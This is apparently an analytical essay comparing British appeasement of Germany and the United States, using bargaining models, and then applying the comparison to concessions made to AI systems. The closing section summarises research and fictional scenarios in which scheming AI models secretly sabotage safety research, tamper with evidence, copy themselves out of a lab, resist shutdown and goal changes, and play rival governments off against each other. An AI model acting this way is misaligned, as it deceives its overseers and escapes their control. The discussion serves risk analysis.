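The evidence about Chamberlain himself points the other way. Bouverie (2019), in *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, says that Chamberlain regretted being so exuberant in promising "peace for our time" but still refused to speed up rearmament after Munich. When Halifax and other ministers pressed him, he answered that he had brought back peace. Bouverie also says that people at the time did not argue for buying time. That is too sweeping, given Ismay's note, but it may well be true of Chamberlain.

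George Peden, a historian of the Treasury, found that Britain was rearming to deter an attack, not to be ready for war at a particular date. This fits Layne's account better than Ripsman and Levy's. Chamberlain also tried to satisfy Hitler in ways that gained no time. In March 1938 he had his ambassador offer Germany a share in governing part of Africa, but Hitler showed little interest. The offer is hard to explain except as an attempt at a lasting settlement.

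The Chiefs of Staff and their officials probably wanted time to rearm, while Chamberlain hoped for peace. The Munich agreement suited both aims, so the extra year of rearmament that followed, however useful, doesn't show why Chamberlain signed.

### Voters, taxes and trade

The political scientists Trubowitz and Harris think leaders are most likely to appease when the need for more security conflicts sharply with their domestic goals. They treat foreign danger and domestic politics as separate, equally basic pressures. A leader who faces a serious threat, but whose party and voters want money spent on other things, will look for a cheap way to deal with the threat, such as leaving the fighting to an ally or trying to buy the enemy off.

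Chamberlain had made his name as a social reformer, and the historian David Dutton thinks he would be remembered as one if his career had ended before 1937. In March 1936, the month German troops entered the Rhineland, the Cabinet formally agreed that rearmament must go ahead "without restriction on social services". Ministers and officials generally believed that paying for rearmament through taxes would bring back the slump. They also worried that arms orders would draw firms away from export markets and increase imports of raw materials.

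Conservative leaders had reason to be nervous about voters. An Act of 1918 had tripled the electorate, and under Britain's voting system a tiny drop in support could lose a party many seats. The Conservatives won 344 seats in 1922 with 38.5 per cent of the vote, and 258 seats a year later with 38 per cent. Chamberlain believed working-class opinion supported his foreign policy. The historian Daniel Hucker, who has studied what evidence there is, broadly agrees.

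The Treasury's spending limits partly reflected political choices, which Trubowitz and Harris help to explain. When ministers said that Britain could not afford to prepare against three powers, they partly meant that they would not raise taxes steeply or cut social services to do it. The limit on defence borrowing could also be raised, and Parliament doubled it from £400 million to £800 million in February 1939. The shortage of skilled workers and factories was a harder limit. Overstretch was therefore partly a result of what ministers chose to spend.

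Other writers look at particular economic interests. Scott Newton argues that the most powerful part of the City of London, Britain's financial centre, depended on good relations with Germany and so wanted an economic understanding for reasons unrelated to fear. Sandra Halperin and Alexander Anievas stress the wish to protect the social order, including hostility to communism. Trubowitz and Harris reply that anti-communism by itself would have pushed Britain into an alliance with Germany, which some on the far right wanted. Instead, the two governments remained distant and suspicious. The bankers' interests may explain why some influential people favoured conciliation, but they don't explain why the policy changed in March 1939, since those interests did not suddenly change then.

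### Choice and misjudgement

R.A.C. Parker, in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993), and Frank McDonough, in a 1998 study, accept that Britain faced real limits but blame Chamberlain for what he did within them. Parker argues that after Germany took Austria in March 1938, Chamberlain could have won enough support at home for a close alliance with France and a policy of containing Germany, presented as a defence of League of Nations principles. Chamberlain preferred conciliation because he believed in it, and he kept believing in it after others had stopped.

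Robert Powell's model is a more charitable version of the same idea: a state makes concessions while it finds out what its rival wants. Britain and Germany in the 1930s were his main historical case, and Treisman accepts that uncertainty about Hitler's aims was probably part of the explanation. Powell and Parker disagree about how much ministers could reasonably have known by 1938, when Hitler had repeatedly broken treaties.

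### When should the concessions have stopped?

All these explanations fit Munich, because by September 1938 Britain had three potential enemies, weak air defences, anxious voters and a Prime Minister who thought he could trust Hitler. They differ more in what they imply would have made Britain stop conceding.

| Explanation | Britain should stop conceding to Germany when |
|---|---|
| Too many enemies | It has one enemy fewer, or a strong new ally |
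| Buying time | Its forces are ready |
| Pressure at home | Voters and the governing party want resistance, or will accept what it costs |
| Misjudgement | Ministers change their minds about Hitler's aims |

Britain stopped appeasing Germany in March 1939. German troops occupied Prague on the 15th, and on the 31st Chamberlain promised to support Poland. None of the three threats had gone away. Japan was still at war in China, Italy was about to seize Albania, and Chamberlain had just warned Australia that the fleet might not be able to come. Britain had no important new ally, and it could not send troops to Poland, just as it could not have sent them to Bohemia. If the number of Britain's enemies had determined its policy in 1938, the policy should have been the same six months later.

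Britain's air defences had improved since Munich, so ministers could threaten war with less fear of an immediate disaster. But the defences did not improve noticeably between 15 and 31 March. People's view of Hitler changed in that fortnight, because until then he had claimed to want only lands where Germans lived. On the day Hitler took Prague, Chamberlain told the House of Commons that Britain should not be deflected from its course. Two days later, in Birmingham, Chamberlain asked whether taking Prague was a step towards dominating the world by force. By then Halifax, many Conservative MPs and much of the press had turned against appeasement.

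The timing therefore favours the explanations based on misjudgement and on pressure at home. It can't distinguish between them, because Chamberlain learnt within the same few days that he had been wrong about Hitler and that his party would not accept more concessions. It also doesn't prove that refusing Hitler in September 1938 would have been as safe as refusing him later, since London had far fewer modern fighters and much less radar cover in 1938.

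The three threats still affected British policy after Prague, as the settlement with Japan at Tientsin shows. Chamberlain also asked Mussolini for help, and was told that Italy would intercede only if France gave up territory. But he made no more concessions to Germany on the scale of Munich.

### Which came first, the warnings or the policy?

Britain began conciliating Germany before the three threats had combined. When it signed the naval agreement with Germany in June 1935, Italy had not yet invaded Ethiopia and was supposed to be a partner against Germany. But Japan was already a danger, and the Admiralty had it in mind. A threat from another power explains this concession better than any other Britain made to Germany, and the threats from Germany and Japan were enough to produce it.

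Chamberlain had also settled on his approach to Austria and Czechoslovakia before 8 December 1937, when the Cabinet discussed the Chiefs of Staff's warning about three enemies. On 26 November, after Halifax's visit to Hitler, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he saw no reason not to offer Germany a bargain. Hitler would promise not to use force against the Austrians and Czechoslovaks, and Britain would promise not to use force to prevent changes he achieved peacefully. So the Cabinet's discussion did not produce the policy. But Chamberlain already knew of the danger, because officials had been warning about Germany and Japan since 1934 and Italy had been hostile since the quarrel over Ethiopia.

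The order of events in March 1938 is harder to judge. Chamberlain ruled out a guarantee to Czechoslovakia in a letter written before the Cabinet considered the Chiefs' advice. But he said in the same letter that he had already consulted the Chiefs and the Foreign Office about the "Grand Alliance" that Churchill was publicly urging.

How he framed the question may have mattered more than when he asked it. He asked the Chiefs about an alliance without the Soviet Union, which had a treaty with the Czechs, and their reply was gloomy. But when they considered the Soviet Union as an ally in September, they were still pessimistic about a war with all three powers, so including it in March might not have changed their advice.

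Ismay's note of 20 September 1938 came too late to shape the decision it supported. On 15 September Chamberlain had told Hitler that he personally accepted the principle of separating the Sudeten Germans from Czechoslovakia. British and French ministers agreed on the 18th that the mainly German districts should go to Germany, and they put this to the Czechs on the 19th. Ismay's argument for delay may have comforted ministers afterwards. The Chiefs had repeated their general warning a few days earlier, so the Cabinet knew of the risks when it decided.

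### What did ministers do with the same warnings?

Ministers disagreed about Czechoslovakia, although they had all received the same military advice. At his second meeting with Chamberlain, Hitler demanded that his troops occupy the Sudetenland almost at once. Chamberlain was inclined to accept, but Halifax, who had supported him until then, told the Cabinet on 25 September that he could not press the Czechs to agree.

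On 27 September 1938 a British envoy told Hitler that Britain would feel obliged to support France if the French fought to defend Czechoslovakia. The Royal Navy then mobilised. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, resigned over the Munich agreement, although his ships would have had to face all three enemies in a war. The Cabinet had come close to accepting war in the conditions that the Chiefs of Staff thought most dangerous.

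The three threats limited Britain's options but did not determine its choice. They ruled out fighting everywhere at once, and they made any war over Czechoslovakia look longer, wider and less certain. They did not force Britain to approach Hitler before he had threatened to invade, to put pressure on the Czechs, or to seek fewer enemies instead of more allies. In 1937 the Chiefs had recommended both reducing the number of enemies and gaining allies.

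Chamberlain would probably have conceded the Sudetenland to Hitler even if Italy and Japan had been friendly, since his own reasons were geography and the danger from German bombers. Italy and Japan mattered more to the Chiefs of Staff, whose advice made it harder for Chamberlain's critics in the Cabinet to argue for war. Without a threat from either country, he might have faced stronger opposition.

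### Could Britain have done something else?

Gustav Schmidt, a historian whom Trubowitz and Harris quote, argues that neither Churchill, nor Eden, nor the Labour Party offered "a genuine alternative to appeasement". He says they also favoured concessions to Italy and Japan on some questions. This is a fair criticism of anyone who opposed all concessions in principle, but conceding to Italy and Japan to resist Germany would have been a different policy from appeasing Germany.

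#### Faster rearmament

Britain was short of factories and skilled workers, so ministers would have had to start rearming faster in about 1934 to make much difference by 1938. At that time, they were cutting the planners' requests. Rearming faster was easier after Munich, when the public had seen trenches dug in London's parks and several ministers wanted to speed up.

More fighters would have made it safer for Britain to defy Hitler, although they could not have saved the Czechs directly. They would not have helped defend Singapore either, so faster air rearmament would have reduced only the threat from Germany.

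#### A firm alliance with France

Early in 1939 Britain agreed to detailed military talks with the French and accepted that it would have to send an army to the Continent. Nothing physical prevented it from making the same promises a year earlier, though the army would have been even less ready to keep them. Parker's claim that the public would have backed such an alliance is plausible but impossible to check, since Chamberlain never asked the public to support one.

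Chamberlain's objections did not depend on how many enemies Britain had. Weeks before Munich he wrote to his sister that it would be wrong to let the decision between peace and war pass to the ruler of another country, "and a lunatic at that". He meant that if Britain announced in advance that it would fight, Hitler could start the war whenever he liked. Chamberlain accepted this risk in March 1939, when he guaranteed Poland's independence.

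#### An agreement with the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union could have helped most, because it alone could have threatened Germany with a large army in the east. But in 1938 there were good reasons to doubt that it could or would help. Stalin had just killed or imprisoned many of his senior officers. The Soviet Union had no border with Czechoslovakia, and the countries in between did not want the Red Army on their soil. Its treaty with the Czechs required it to help them only if France did so first.

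These doubts carried less weight after Britain had guaranteed Poland, which its forces could not reach. In April 1939 the Soviet government proposed an alliance with Britain and France. By mid-May the Chiefs of Staff favoured an agreement, largely because they feared that Stalin might otherwise make a deal with Hitler. Chamberlain disliked the idea so much that he talked of resigning rather than signing an alliance, according to the diary of Sir Alexander Cadogan, the Foreign Office's senior official.

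A shortage of forces does not easily explain this, because Britain's own military advisers were citing that shortage as the main argument for the alliance. Chamberlain deeply distrusted the Soviet Union, doubted the value of its army and feared dividing Europe into two hostile blocs. He gave way to his colleagues before the end of May and agreed to negotiate. The talks dragged on into August and stalled over Poland's refusal to let Soviet troops cross its territory. Anievas notes that the British government did not use all its influence to change the Poles' minds.

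A Prime Minister more willing to ally with the Soviet Union might still have failed to reach an agreement. On 23 August 1939 Stalin signed a pact with Hitler, who offered him eastern Poland and a free hand in much of the Baltic. Britain could not match that offer without giving away Poland, which it had just promised to defend.

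## Why did giving way succeed with the United States and fail with Germany?

The United States stopped threatening Britain after the Alaskan award of 1903, but Germany took Prague less than six months after the Munich agreement. In both periods, British ministers made concessions while other rivals were pressing them, so this pressure alone can't explain the different results. The table compares the cases on five points that might explain them.

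| | United States, 1895–1906 | Germany, 1935–39 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it the main danger? | No, ministers worried more about France and Russia | Yes, from 1934 in the planners' view |
| What was the thing conceded worth? | Little to Britain, more to Canada | Little to Britain directly, a great deal to the Czechs and the French |
| Did it make the taker stronger? | Slightly and slowly, through the canal | Greatly and within months |
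| Did it free British forces? | Yes, mostly ships | No, but it gave Britain time to build fighters and radar |
| How did other rivals react? | France challenged Britain on the Nile and backed down | Italy seized Albania, and the Soviet Union came to terms with Germany |

Some of these points separate the cases less than they seem to. Britain gave away very little of its own in either period. The concessions to the Americans didn't release many soldiers either. Britain saved more by bringing its ships home and not building a fleet to match the American one. Munich released nothing that Britain could send elsewhere, and within seven months Britain had taken on several new commitments in Europe.

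Mitchell (2022) warns that when a state has enemies on several sides, a ruler who sends his armies to one frontier must anticipate how his enemies will react elsewhere. A government that makes concessions must do the same. After Munich, Hungary annexed parts of Slovakia, as Teaching the Holocaust (2018) notes, and Italy and the Soviet Union made their own moves in 1939. Hungary was profiting from Germany's strength, and Stalin from what Hitler could offer him, so these governments had not necessarily decided that Britain was weak.

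A more important difference is that Germany was the main danger to Britain. A government that gives way to a lesser rival keeps its strength for the greater one, and it can usually survive misjudging the lesser rival. It is less likely to survive misjudging its most dangerous enemy. Even so, conceding to that enemy could be sensible if it bought time and gave the enemy nothing useful. Much therefore depends on whether a concession strengthens the state that receives it, a factor Treisman's model leaves out.

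### When a concession changes the next demand

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states that share a territory. In each round the challenger announces a new division, and the defender either accepts it or goes to war. Both sides suffer losses in a war, and the winner takes the whole territory. The odds of winning depend on how much each side held in the previous round. A defender that fights immediately therefore fights at the old odds, before the challenger can use its gains, while one that accepts will face a stronger challenger in the next round.

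Neither side is uncertain about anything in this model. The challenger always demands the most the defender would give up to avoid a fight. The outcome depends on how much each gain improves the challenger's odds of winning a war.

Suppose each side starts with half the territory and values each round at nine-tenths of the one before. Suppose also that the defender's losses from fighting a war would equal the value of the whole territory for one round. Fearon's formulas then give these results.

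| Rise in the challenger's chance of winning for each 1 per cent of the territory it gains | First demand | Where the demands end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent of the territory | At once, with a 60–40 division |
| Half a percentage point | About 1.8 per cent | Gradually, near a 70–30 division |
| 1 percentage point | 1 per cent | When the defender has nothing left |
| 2 percentage points | About 0.5 per cent | When the defender has nothing left |

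The challenger's first demand is smallest in the cases where the defender ends up worst off. A defender that knows it is giving up future strength as well as land will accept only a small loss at a time, but the challenger keeps demanding more. A small opening demand is therefore no evidence that the challenger will stop early.

In the second row, the defender's chances in a war fall more slowly than its holdings. War becomes increasingly attractive compared with what it has left, until it would refuse any further demand. In the fourth row, each concession leaves the defender weaker but otherwise in the same position.

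These examples assume that the challenger makes all the offers. If the two sides start with equal shares, a different bargaining procedure could produce a different result. But Fearon shows that if they start out unequal enough and gains change the odds a great deal, the weaker side loses everything or nearly everything under any procedure, as long as the two sides avoid war and the concessions all go in one direction.

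In this model, peace lasts as long as a small transfer of territory changes the odds of winning a war only a little. Fearon points out that this condition may fail at a river, a mountain range or a line of border forts, where losing a small area can make a country suddenly much easier to conquer. The defender may then prefer fighting to conceding anything. The two sides face a commitment problem. Both would be better off if the challenger could promise not to exploit its new advantage, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was strong enough to profit from breaking it.

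An overstretched defender does worse in this model. If its other rivals double what a war would cost it, the first demand in the third row rises from 1 to 2 per cent of the territory, and the demands in the second row stop only at 90–10. An impatient government, one that is mainly trying to get through the next year, also gives up more. If both sides value the next round at eight-tenths of this one instead of nine-tenths, the first demand in the third row rises from 1 to 4 per cent.

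### What Germany gained at Munich

Full mobilisation in September 1938 gave Czechoslovakia an army of about 1.5 million men. *The Evolution of Czechoslovak Defence Planning, 1918-1992* (Polnar, 2022) gives a total of 42 divisions, 2,500 artillery pieces, 348 tanks and 568 combat aircraft. Other counts put the army closer to 35 divisions.

The country had also fortified its border. By 1938 it had built more than 200 large forts and nearly 10,000 of 15,000 planned pillboxes, according to *Czechoslovak Mobilisation of 1938* (Binar, 2025). The builders did not expect to finish until 1951. One of the weak sections was southern Moravia, which bordered Austria and so faced Germany once Germany had annexed Austria.

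Binar estimates that 126,500 men, about one in ten, ignored the call-up, including many of the country's Germans. Czech planners thought the country risked defeat if it had to fight Germany alone for more than three weeks. They expected Germany to try to win in ten days by cutting the country in two near Brno.

The British Chiefs of Staff were therefore probably right that nobody could save Bohemia. But the Czech army was valuable to Britain and France, because Germany would have had to use men, aircraft and time to defeat it.

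German troops occupied the borderland, with its forts, in the first ten days of October 1938. According to World History Encyclopedia, the area also held a significant part of the country's heavy industry. The Czech army shrank to about 139,500 men, compared with a previous peacetime strength of nearly 200,000, and it no longer had a defensible frontier behind which to mobilise. Czechoslovakia made and exported artillery and small arms, as Osprey Publishing notes. The Škoda works, which built its tanks, stayed in Czech hands until March 1939, when Germany took the rest of the Czech lands without a battle. Those lands became an important arms base for the German war effort.

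Munich closely resembles Fearon's example of border forts. Germany received a strip of Czechoslovakia's land, and Czechoslovakia, which could have put up a serious defence in September 1938, could not do so in March 1939.

#### Why a promise was not enough

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives Czechoslovakia at Munich as an example of states bargaining over a source of military power. Powell shows that such disputes have the same cause as many preventive wars. A state that is about to lose strength will accept peace only if its rival promises to treat it well later, but the rival will want to break that promise once it is stronger. If the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting, no believable promise is enough, and the weakening state does better to fight immediately.

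Powell also corrects Fearon's result that even a tiny jump in the challenger's chance of winning can cause a war between patient states. In Fearon's model a state suffers a war's losses only once, so they hardly matter to a state that looks far enough ahead. If war instead permanently destroys part of what the states are fighting over, the jump has to be large. If it destroys a fifth, the challenger's chance of winning must rise by at least 25 percentage points to cause a war.

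Nobody can say whether Munich changed Germany's chances by that much. British planners also expected rearmament to improve Britain's chances, an effect that Fearon's model does not allow for. General Ismay weighed both effects when he advised delay.

In a speech on 26 September 1938, which appears in the Nuremberg judgment reproduced by PHDN, Hitler promised that once the Sudeten dispute was settled there would be "no more territorial problems for Germany in Europe", and he offered to guarantee the rest of the Czech state. Seven months later, in *Extract from Speech by Herr Hitler to the Reichstag*, Hitler (1939) argued that the Munich agreement could never have been final because it had left other problems unsolved. By then the Czech army no longer existed, and Britain and France could punish him only by fighting a general war without its help.

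Ministers were also unsure what Hitler wanted. After Germany annexed Austria, Sir Alexander Cadogan of the Foreign Office wrote that taking in the Austrians and Sudeten Germans might be only the first step in expanding eastwards, but that Britain should not rush to conclusions. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Powell notes that Britain grew readier to fight as it became surer of Hitler's aims. He concludes that the war did not come from a misunderstanding that better information would have cleared up.

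### What the Americans gained

The Alaskan strip made almost no difference to who would win a war between Britain and the United States, because Canada's long frontier was exposed whoever owned its inlets.

The canal was a more serious transfer, as the Admiralty had warned, but it did not open until 1914. By then the United States had built a large navy with its own money in its own yards, and Britain could not have prevented that by keeping the 1850 treaty. By contrast, if Britain and France had helped the Czechs keep their forts, Germany would have had to fight to take them.

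The Americans could have broken their promise to keep the canal neutral as easily as Hitler broke his. No court could have stopped them, and by 1905 Britain had withdrawn the squadrons it might have used to oppose them. The settlement lasted because the United States did not try to use its growing advantage against Britain.

### Can a declining state buy an end to the demands?

*Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) cites the Anglo-American case as a puzzle. Britain gave up its influence in the Western Hemisphere just when American power was growing fastest, although the usual theory would predict a preventive war.

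They distinguish between two ways of keeping the peace. In appeasement, the rising state keeps arming, and the declining state keeps making the smallest concession that will avoid a war. In a grand bargain, the declining state makes a larger offer and repeats it as long as its rival stops arming.

Their argument depends on the cost of arms. A rising state that fought now could stop paying for arms afterwards, so each concession must also cover the cost of staying armed. In a long rivalry, these additions can come to more than a war would cost. The declining state can then credibly threaten to fight if its rival goes on arming, and this threat makes the rival keep to the bargain. The two sides can reach such a bargain even after years of small concessions, as long as enough of the shift in power is still to come.

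Their main example is Britain's rivalry with Russia in Asia. They class the British concessions of 1873, 1885 and 1895 as appeasement and the agreement of 1907 as a grand bargain, because Russia promised not to build railways in the British part of Persia and dropped its plan to extend a line from Tashkent to the Afghan border. Edward Grey, who made the agreement as Foreign Secretary, had complained in 1902 that Britain's piecemeal policy combined "the disadvantages both of yielding and of resistance". However, Russia's recent defeat by Japan gave it another reason to settle, and the Soviet government denounced the tsar's treaties in 1918.

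Neither the American nor the German case fits this pattern well. The United States accepted no limit on its fast-growing navy, and Britain never threatened war if the Americans kept building. The Munich agreement did not limit German arms either. The 1935 naval agreement with Germany came closest, because it limited a rival's arms, but Britain was not ready to fight to enforce it.

### What competing threats leave out

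Competing threats make conceding less harmful than fighting in the short term, because fighting one rival weakens a state against the others. But they don't affect whether the bargain will hold, which depends on what the other side wants and what the concession enables it to do. The threats from Italy and Japan gave Britain good reasons to avoid war in September 1938, but no reason to think that Hitler would stop or that holding the Czech forts would not make Germany more dangerous.

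Ministers could judge a rival's aims only from its past conduct, and a government often learns whether those aims are limited only after it has conceded. It can judge more easily what it is handing over. In 1939, for example, Britain settled a dispute with Japan at Tientsin by handing over four prisoners and making a statement about China. Japan's aims proved to be very wide, and it attacked Britain a little over two years later. But the concessions had added almost nothing to Japan's strength, so Britain lost little by misjudging how long the peace would last.

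#### Two cases

Two cases can't establish a rule. The United States and Germany differed in many ways that the table omits, including language, trade, distance and form of government, any of which could have affected the results. Historians also picked these two cases because one ended well and the other badly.

Britain's other concessions provide a little more evidence. Its agreements with France and Russia held, and both sides gave something up. Italy was a lesser danger than Germany, but Britain's concessions to it achieved little, so conciliating a secondary rival does not guarantee success. These cases are not independent, because the same few governments made the concessions under the same pressures.

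Studies of larger samples give only weak support to theories about shifting power. Frendem and colleagues report that one measure of expected shifts helps to predict conflict but accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in it, so it would be unwise to expect the five points to predict the next case.

#### Hindsight

In *Before It's Too Late*, Dilawar interviews the historian P. E. Caquet, who argues that Britain and France would have spared themselves years of war by standing by Czechoslovakia in 1938. He may be right, but his argument depends on how a war that never happened would have gone, including how hard France would have attacked in the west. The Czechs expected to lose if they fought alone.

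It is fairer to judge ministers by what they could have known at the time. In 1938 they knew how large the Czech army was, and Ismay had warned them of what Germany would gain, but they did not know that Hitler would go on to Prague. The ministers who gave up Britain's canal rights knew that the American navy would benefit but could not be sure what it would do with the advantage. By this standard, the canal treaty was more of a gamble than it now looks. The case against Munich is weaker than it became after Prague, but some of it remains, because ministers could see in advance that the agreement would shift power to Germany.

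#### American aims

Britain's concessions removed occasions for war with the United States. Cleveland had hinted at force over Venezuela, and Roosevelt over Alaska. The Americans wanted particular things and were prepared to risk a fight over them, so Britain could settle the disputes without having to change what the Americans wanted. But the policy deserves less credit for the long peace than it often receives, because the United States did not want to attack Britain apart from these disputes.

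The objection also reveals a weakness in Fearon's model, in which every state takes whatever it can get without a war. By 1905 the United States was strong enough to press Britain over Canada but didn't, which the model can't explain.

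## How could rivalry among AI developers and states lead people to concede to AI systems?

British ministers conceded to governments that made demands and could sign treaties. AI companies usually give their systems more freedom without the systems having asked for anything. A company may let a system change software without human review because a competitor already does so and works faster. If the company instead promised never to delete a system in return for honest work, it would be bargaining with the system.

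People might describe two things with different causes as conceding to AI. Strictly speaking, a concession means giving an AI system something it seeks, such as resources, permissions or protection, to avoid conflict or secure its cooperation. The system must want something and be able to do harm or withhold its help. Competitive loosening means giving a system more autonomy, or weakening the checks on it, to keep up with a rival, and it can happen even if the system wants nothing. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would give the system less if it were harmless and always obeyed.

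The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. A system with hidden aims could do excellent work and conceal its failures, and so encourage its developer to loosen control in ways that served those aims, without the system ever asking for it.

Rivalry could push people towards real concessions in three ways. Confronting a system they distrust takes time that a rival would use to get ahead. Rivals may each want a system's help and compete for it by offering the system more. A system may also play rivals against one another, for example by exaggerating to each what the other is doing.

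### Why would anyone bargain with an AI system?

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers intended, and scheming if it also hides its aims and works against the developers. In June 2025, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argued for paying such systems to cooperate, in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*.

They imagine a company whose AI model does all its software engineering by March 2028. The model secretly wants power but is too weak to seize it. It does most of its work properly but sometimes sabotages safety research, where mistakes are hard to spot. The company never finds out. In December 2028 it deploys a more capable model, which eventually takes over. They think the company could have avoided this by making a deal with the earlier model.

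The argument concerns "early" schemers, which have at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Better models will soon replace such a system, so its aims will survive only if a successor takes over and chooses to serve them. A successor might happen to share those aims, or might reward the early system for helping. The early system could also try to shape its successor's training, but it would have to do so in secret. The company has already failed to give a model the aims it intended, even though it could work openly. A modest payment from the company may therefore be the early system's best option.

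AI systems cannot make legally binding contracts, so the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. The system could spend some of the money once the company had verified part of the system's work. The rest would stay invested until people had better tools to check whether the system had kept the agreement. In return, the system would demonstrate its own misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report the security holes it knew about.

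The main obstacle to a deal is trust. A system that admits to scheming gives away its most valuable information, and it will normally forget the negotiation while the company remembers it. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris think people may struggle to make promises that a system would believe, and they mention that a tense future with several competing developers could make this worse. A company that is losing a race may need the promised money itself, or may merge with a competitor that promised nothing. So rivalry can make a company keener to offer a deal while making the system less likely to trust the company.

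A later reply, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, recommends avoiding this problem where possible by favouring deals that both sides can complete and verify soon over deals that depend on long-term promises. This seems especially sensible when nobody knows which companies will still lead in two years.

A company with no competitors could also fail to detect a scheming model, so the case for these deals doesn't depend on rivalry, but it does require the system to be fairly weak. Redwood Research acknowledges that a powerful system with unlimited ambitions might ignore any offer, or want a substantial share of control over the future. The case also depends on the system's aims staying the same from one task to the next, but researchers disagree about how coherent the goals of AI models are, if they have any, according to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds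 crazy. Is it?*

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a broader concession, which legislatures rather than companies would make. They argue that under present law, humans and advanced AI systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best by permanently disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other did, although the conflict would do both great harm. They would give AI systems some of the private-law rights that corporations have, including the rights to make contracts and hold property. A system that could trade and keep what it earned would have something to lose in a war.

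Their game has only two sides, humans and AIs. If several states were competing for the help of AI systems, each might offer them better rights than the others did. Legislators would then be setting these rights partly to compete with other states, and might go further than safety alone would justify.

### When confronting a system costs time

The outcome of AI 2027, a fictional scenario by a team of forecasters, depends on one such decision. In October 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, an invented American company, report that its best model, Agent-4, may be misaligned, and they want the company to stop using it. The evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem.

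The scenario also has an ending in which the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain eventually replaces Agent-4 with a model whose reasoning people can read. The new model makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, so OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent shrinks. The President protects that lead by having the five American companies trailing OpenBrain sell it most of their computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. Without those computers, OpenBrain could have lost its lead by making the safer choice.

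#### An example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a developer is three months ahead of its only rival when it begins to distrust its best model. Replacing the model would take six months, with no other progress in that time, so the developer would end up three months behind.

- The developer values winning the race safely at 100, a safe win by its rival at 60 and a disaster at 0.
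- If it keeps using the model, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. With a replacement, it is 2 per cent.
- The rival's own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the rival wins.
- The developer is sure to win if it stays ahead. If it falls behind, it still wins one time in five.
- The model would cooperate in return for a payment that costs the developer 3 points, and its cooperation would halve the chance of disaster to 5 per cent.

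The table shows what the developer can expect from each choice, leaving aside any other cost of delay.

| Choice | With no rival | With a rival three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model | 90 | 90 |
| Replace it | 98 | About 63 |
| Pay it to cooperate | 92 | 92 |

Without a rival, the developer should replace the model, because even a deal in which the model asked for nothing would bring it only 95 points. With a rival, replacing the model usually means losing the race, so the developer's best choice is to make concessions. The rival has worsened the developer's best alternative to a deal, though the model is no more dangerous than before. The developer would now concede up to 5 points, since conceding more would leave it worse off than carrying on without a deal.

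If no deal were available, the developer would keep using the model until the chance of disaster reached about 37 per cent. Without a rival, it would replace the model at any risk above 2 per cent.

The result depends on the size of the developer's lead and how much it fears its rival. If a replacement took two months instead of six, the developer would stay ahead and should replace the model. If it thought a safe win by its rival was as good as its own, replacing the model would be worth about 92, almost the same as conceding. A developer that convinces itself that only it can be trusted with advanced AI will therefore find it harder to give up a dangerous model.

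The deal may also fail. If the model took the payment and went on as before, the developer would expect only 87. Paying is better than carrying on only if the deal has more than a 60 per cent chance of working. Giving the model computing power or permissions could also strengthen it, which the example leaves out.

#### When a rival makes refusal easier

A rival can also make it easier to give up a system if the rival's own system is a good substitute. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the earlier scenario by placing two American companies just a month behind OpenBrain. The government has Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, examine each other. Agent-4 interferes with the evidence, and the results are ambiguous. But the President decides he cannot allow a system to operate if it is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and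 he orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

He does this even though it could mean losing the race to China. But Elara-3 is still running, under strict controls, and soon takes over most of OpenBrain's computers. He gives up one system without giving up advanced AI, whereas the developer in the invented example above had no replacement for its model for six months.

### When rivals bid for a system's help

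According to the summary by Patel (2023) in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman thinks that AI systems trying to take over could deal with governments separately, offering technology and other advantages to countries that collaborated with them. They could also threaten to use biological weapons or launch cyberattacks on infrastructure. A government might therefore concede out of fear, hope of gain, or both.

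Rivalry makes such an offer hard to refuse. In another example with invented numbers, a system offers to help two hostile states in return for a concession that each values at 8. The help is worth 10 to a state if its rival lacks it, but only 2 if both have it, because the advantages largely cancel. If only one state has the help, the other loses 10.

A state gains 2 by accepting the AI system's terms if its rival refuses them. If its rival accepts, the state loses 6 by accepting and 10 by refusing. Each state therefore does better by accepting, whatever the other does. When both accept, each ends up 6 worse off than if both had refused. The system could ask for almost 10 and still get both to accept.

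In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it before it is shut down, and hides other copies around the world. In November 2027 it puts its files on the internet, where any government with enough computers can run them. It then tells the leaders of several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and that countries without its help will soon fall behind those that have it.

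In a rival bid, the American government offers to share 15 per cent of its AI computing power, with access to Elara-3, among countries that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4. Its closest allies also get limited votes on important AI decisions. It threatens countries that run Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of their diplomats. Many governments accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, do not, because the offer would leave them dependent on Washington.

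These governments start by giving Agent-4 only minor tasks. Meanwhile it secretly helps criminal and terrorist groups, so that governments need it more for policing and cyber defence. As the danger of war rises, many let it control the targeting of drones and missiles.

The story works only if the system can reach more than one possible partner and its hosts cannot retrain it to do what they want. A model inside a single company's closely monitored computers could not easily reach other partners. The scenario assumes that Agent-4 can resist any change to its goals. A government that could alter its copy would get the help without conceding anything. Bidding for a system's help therefore becomes more likely as systems get better at escaping and at protecting their goals.

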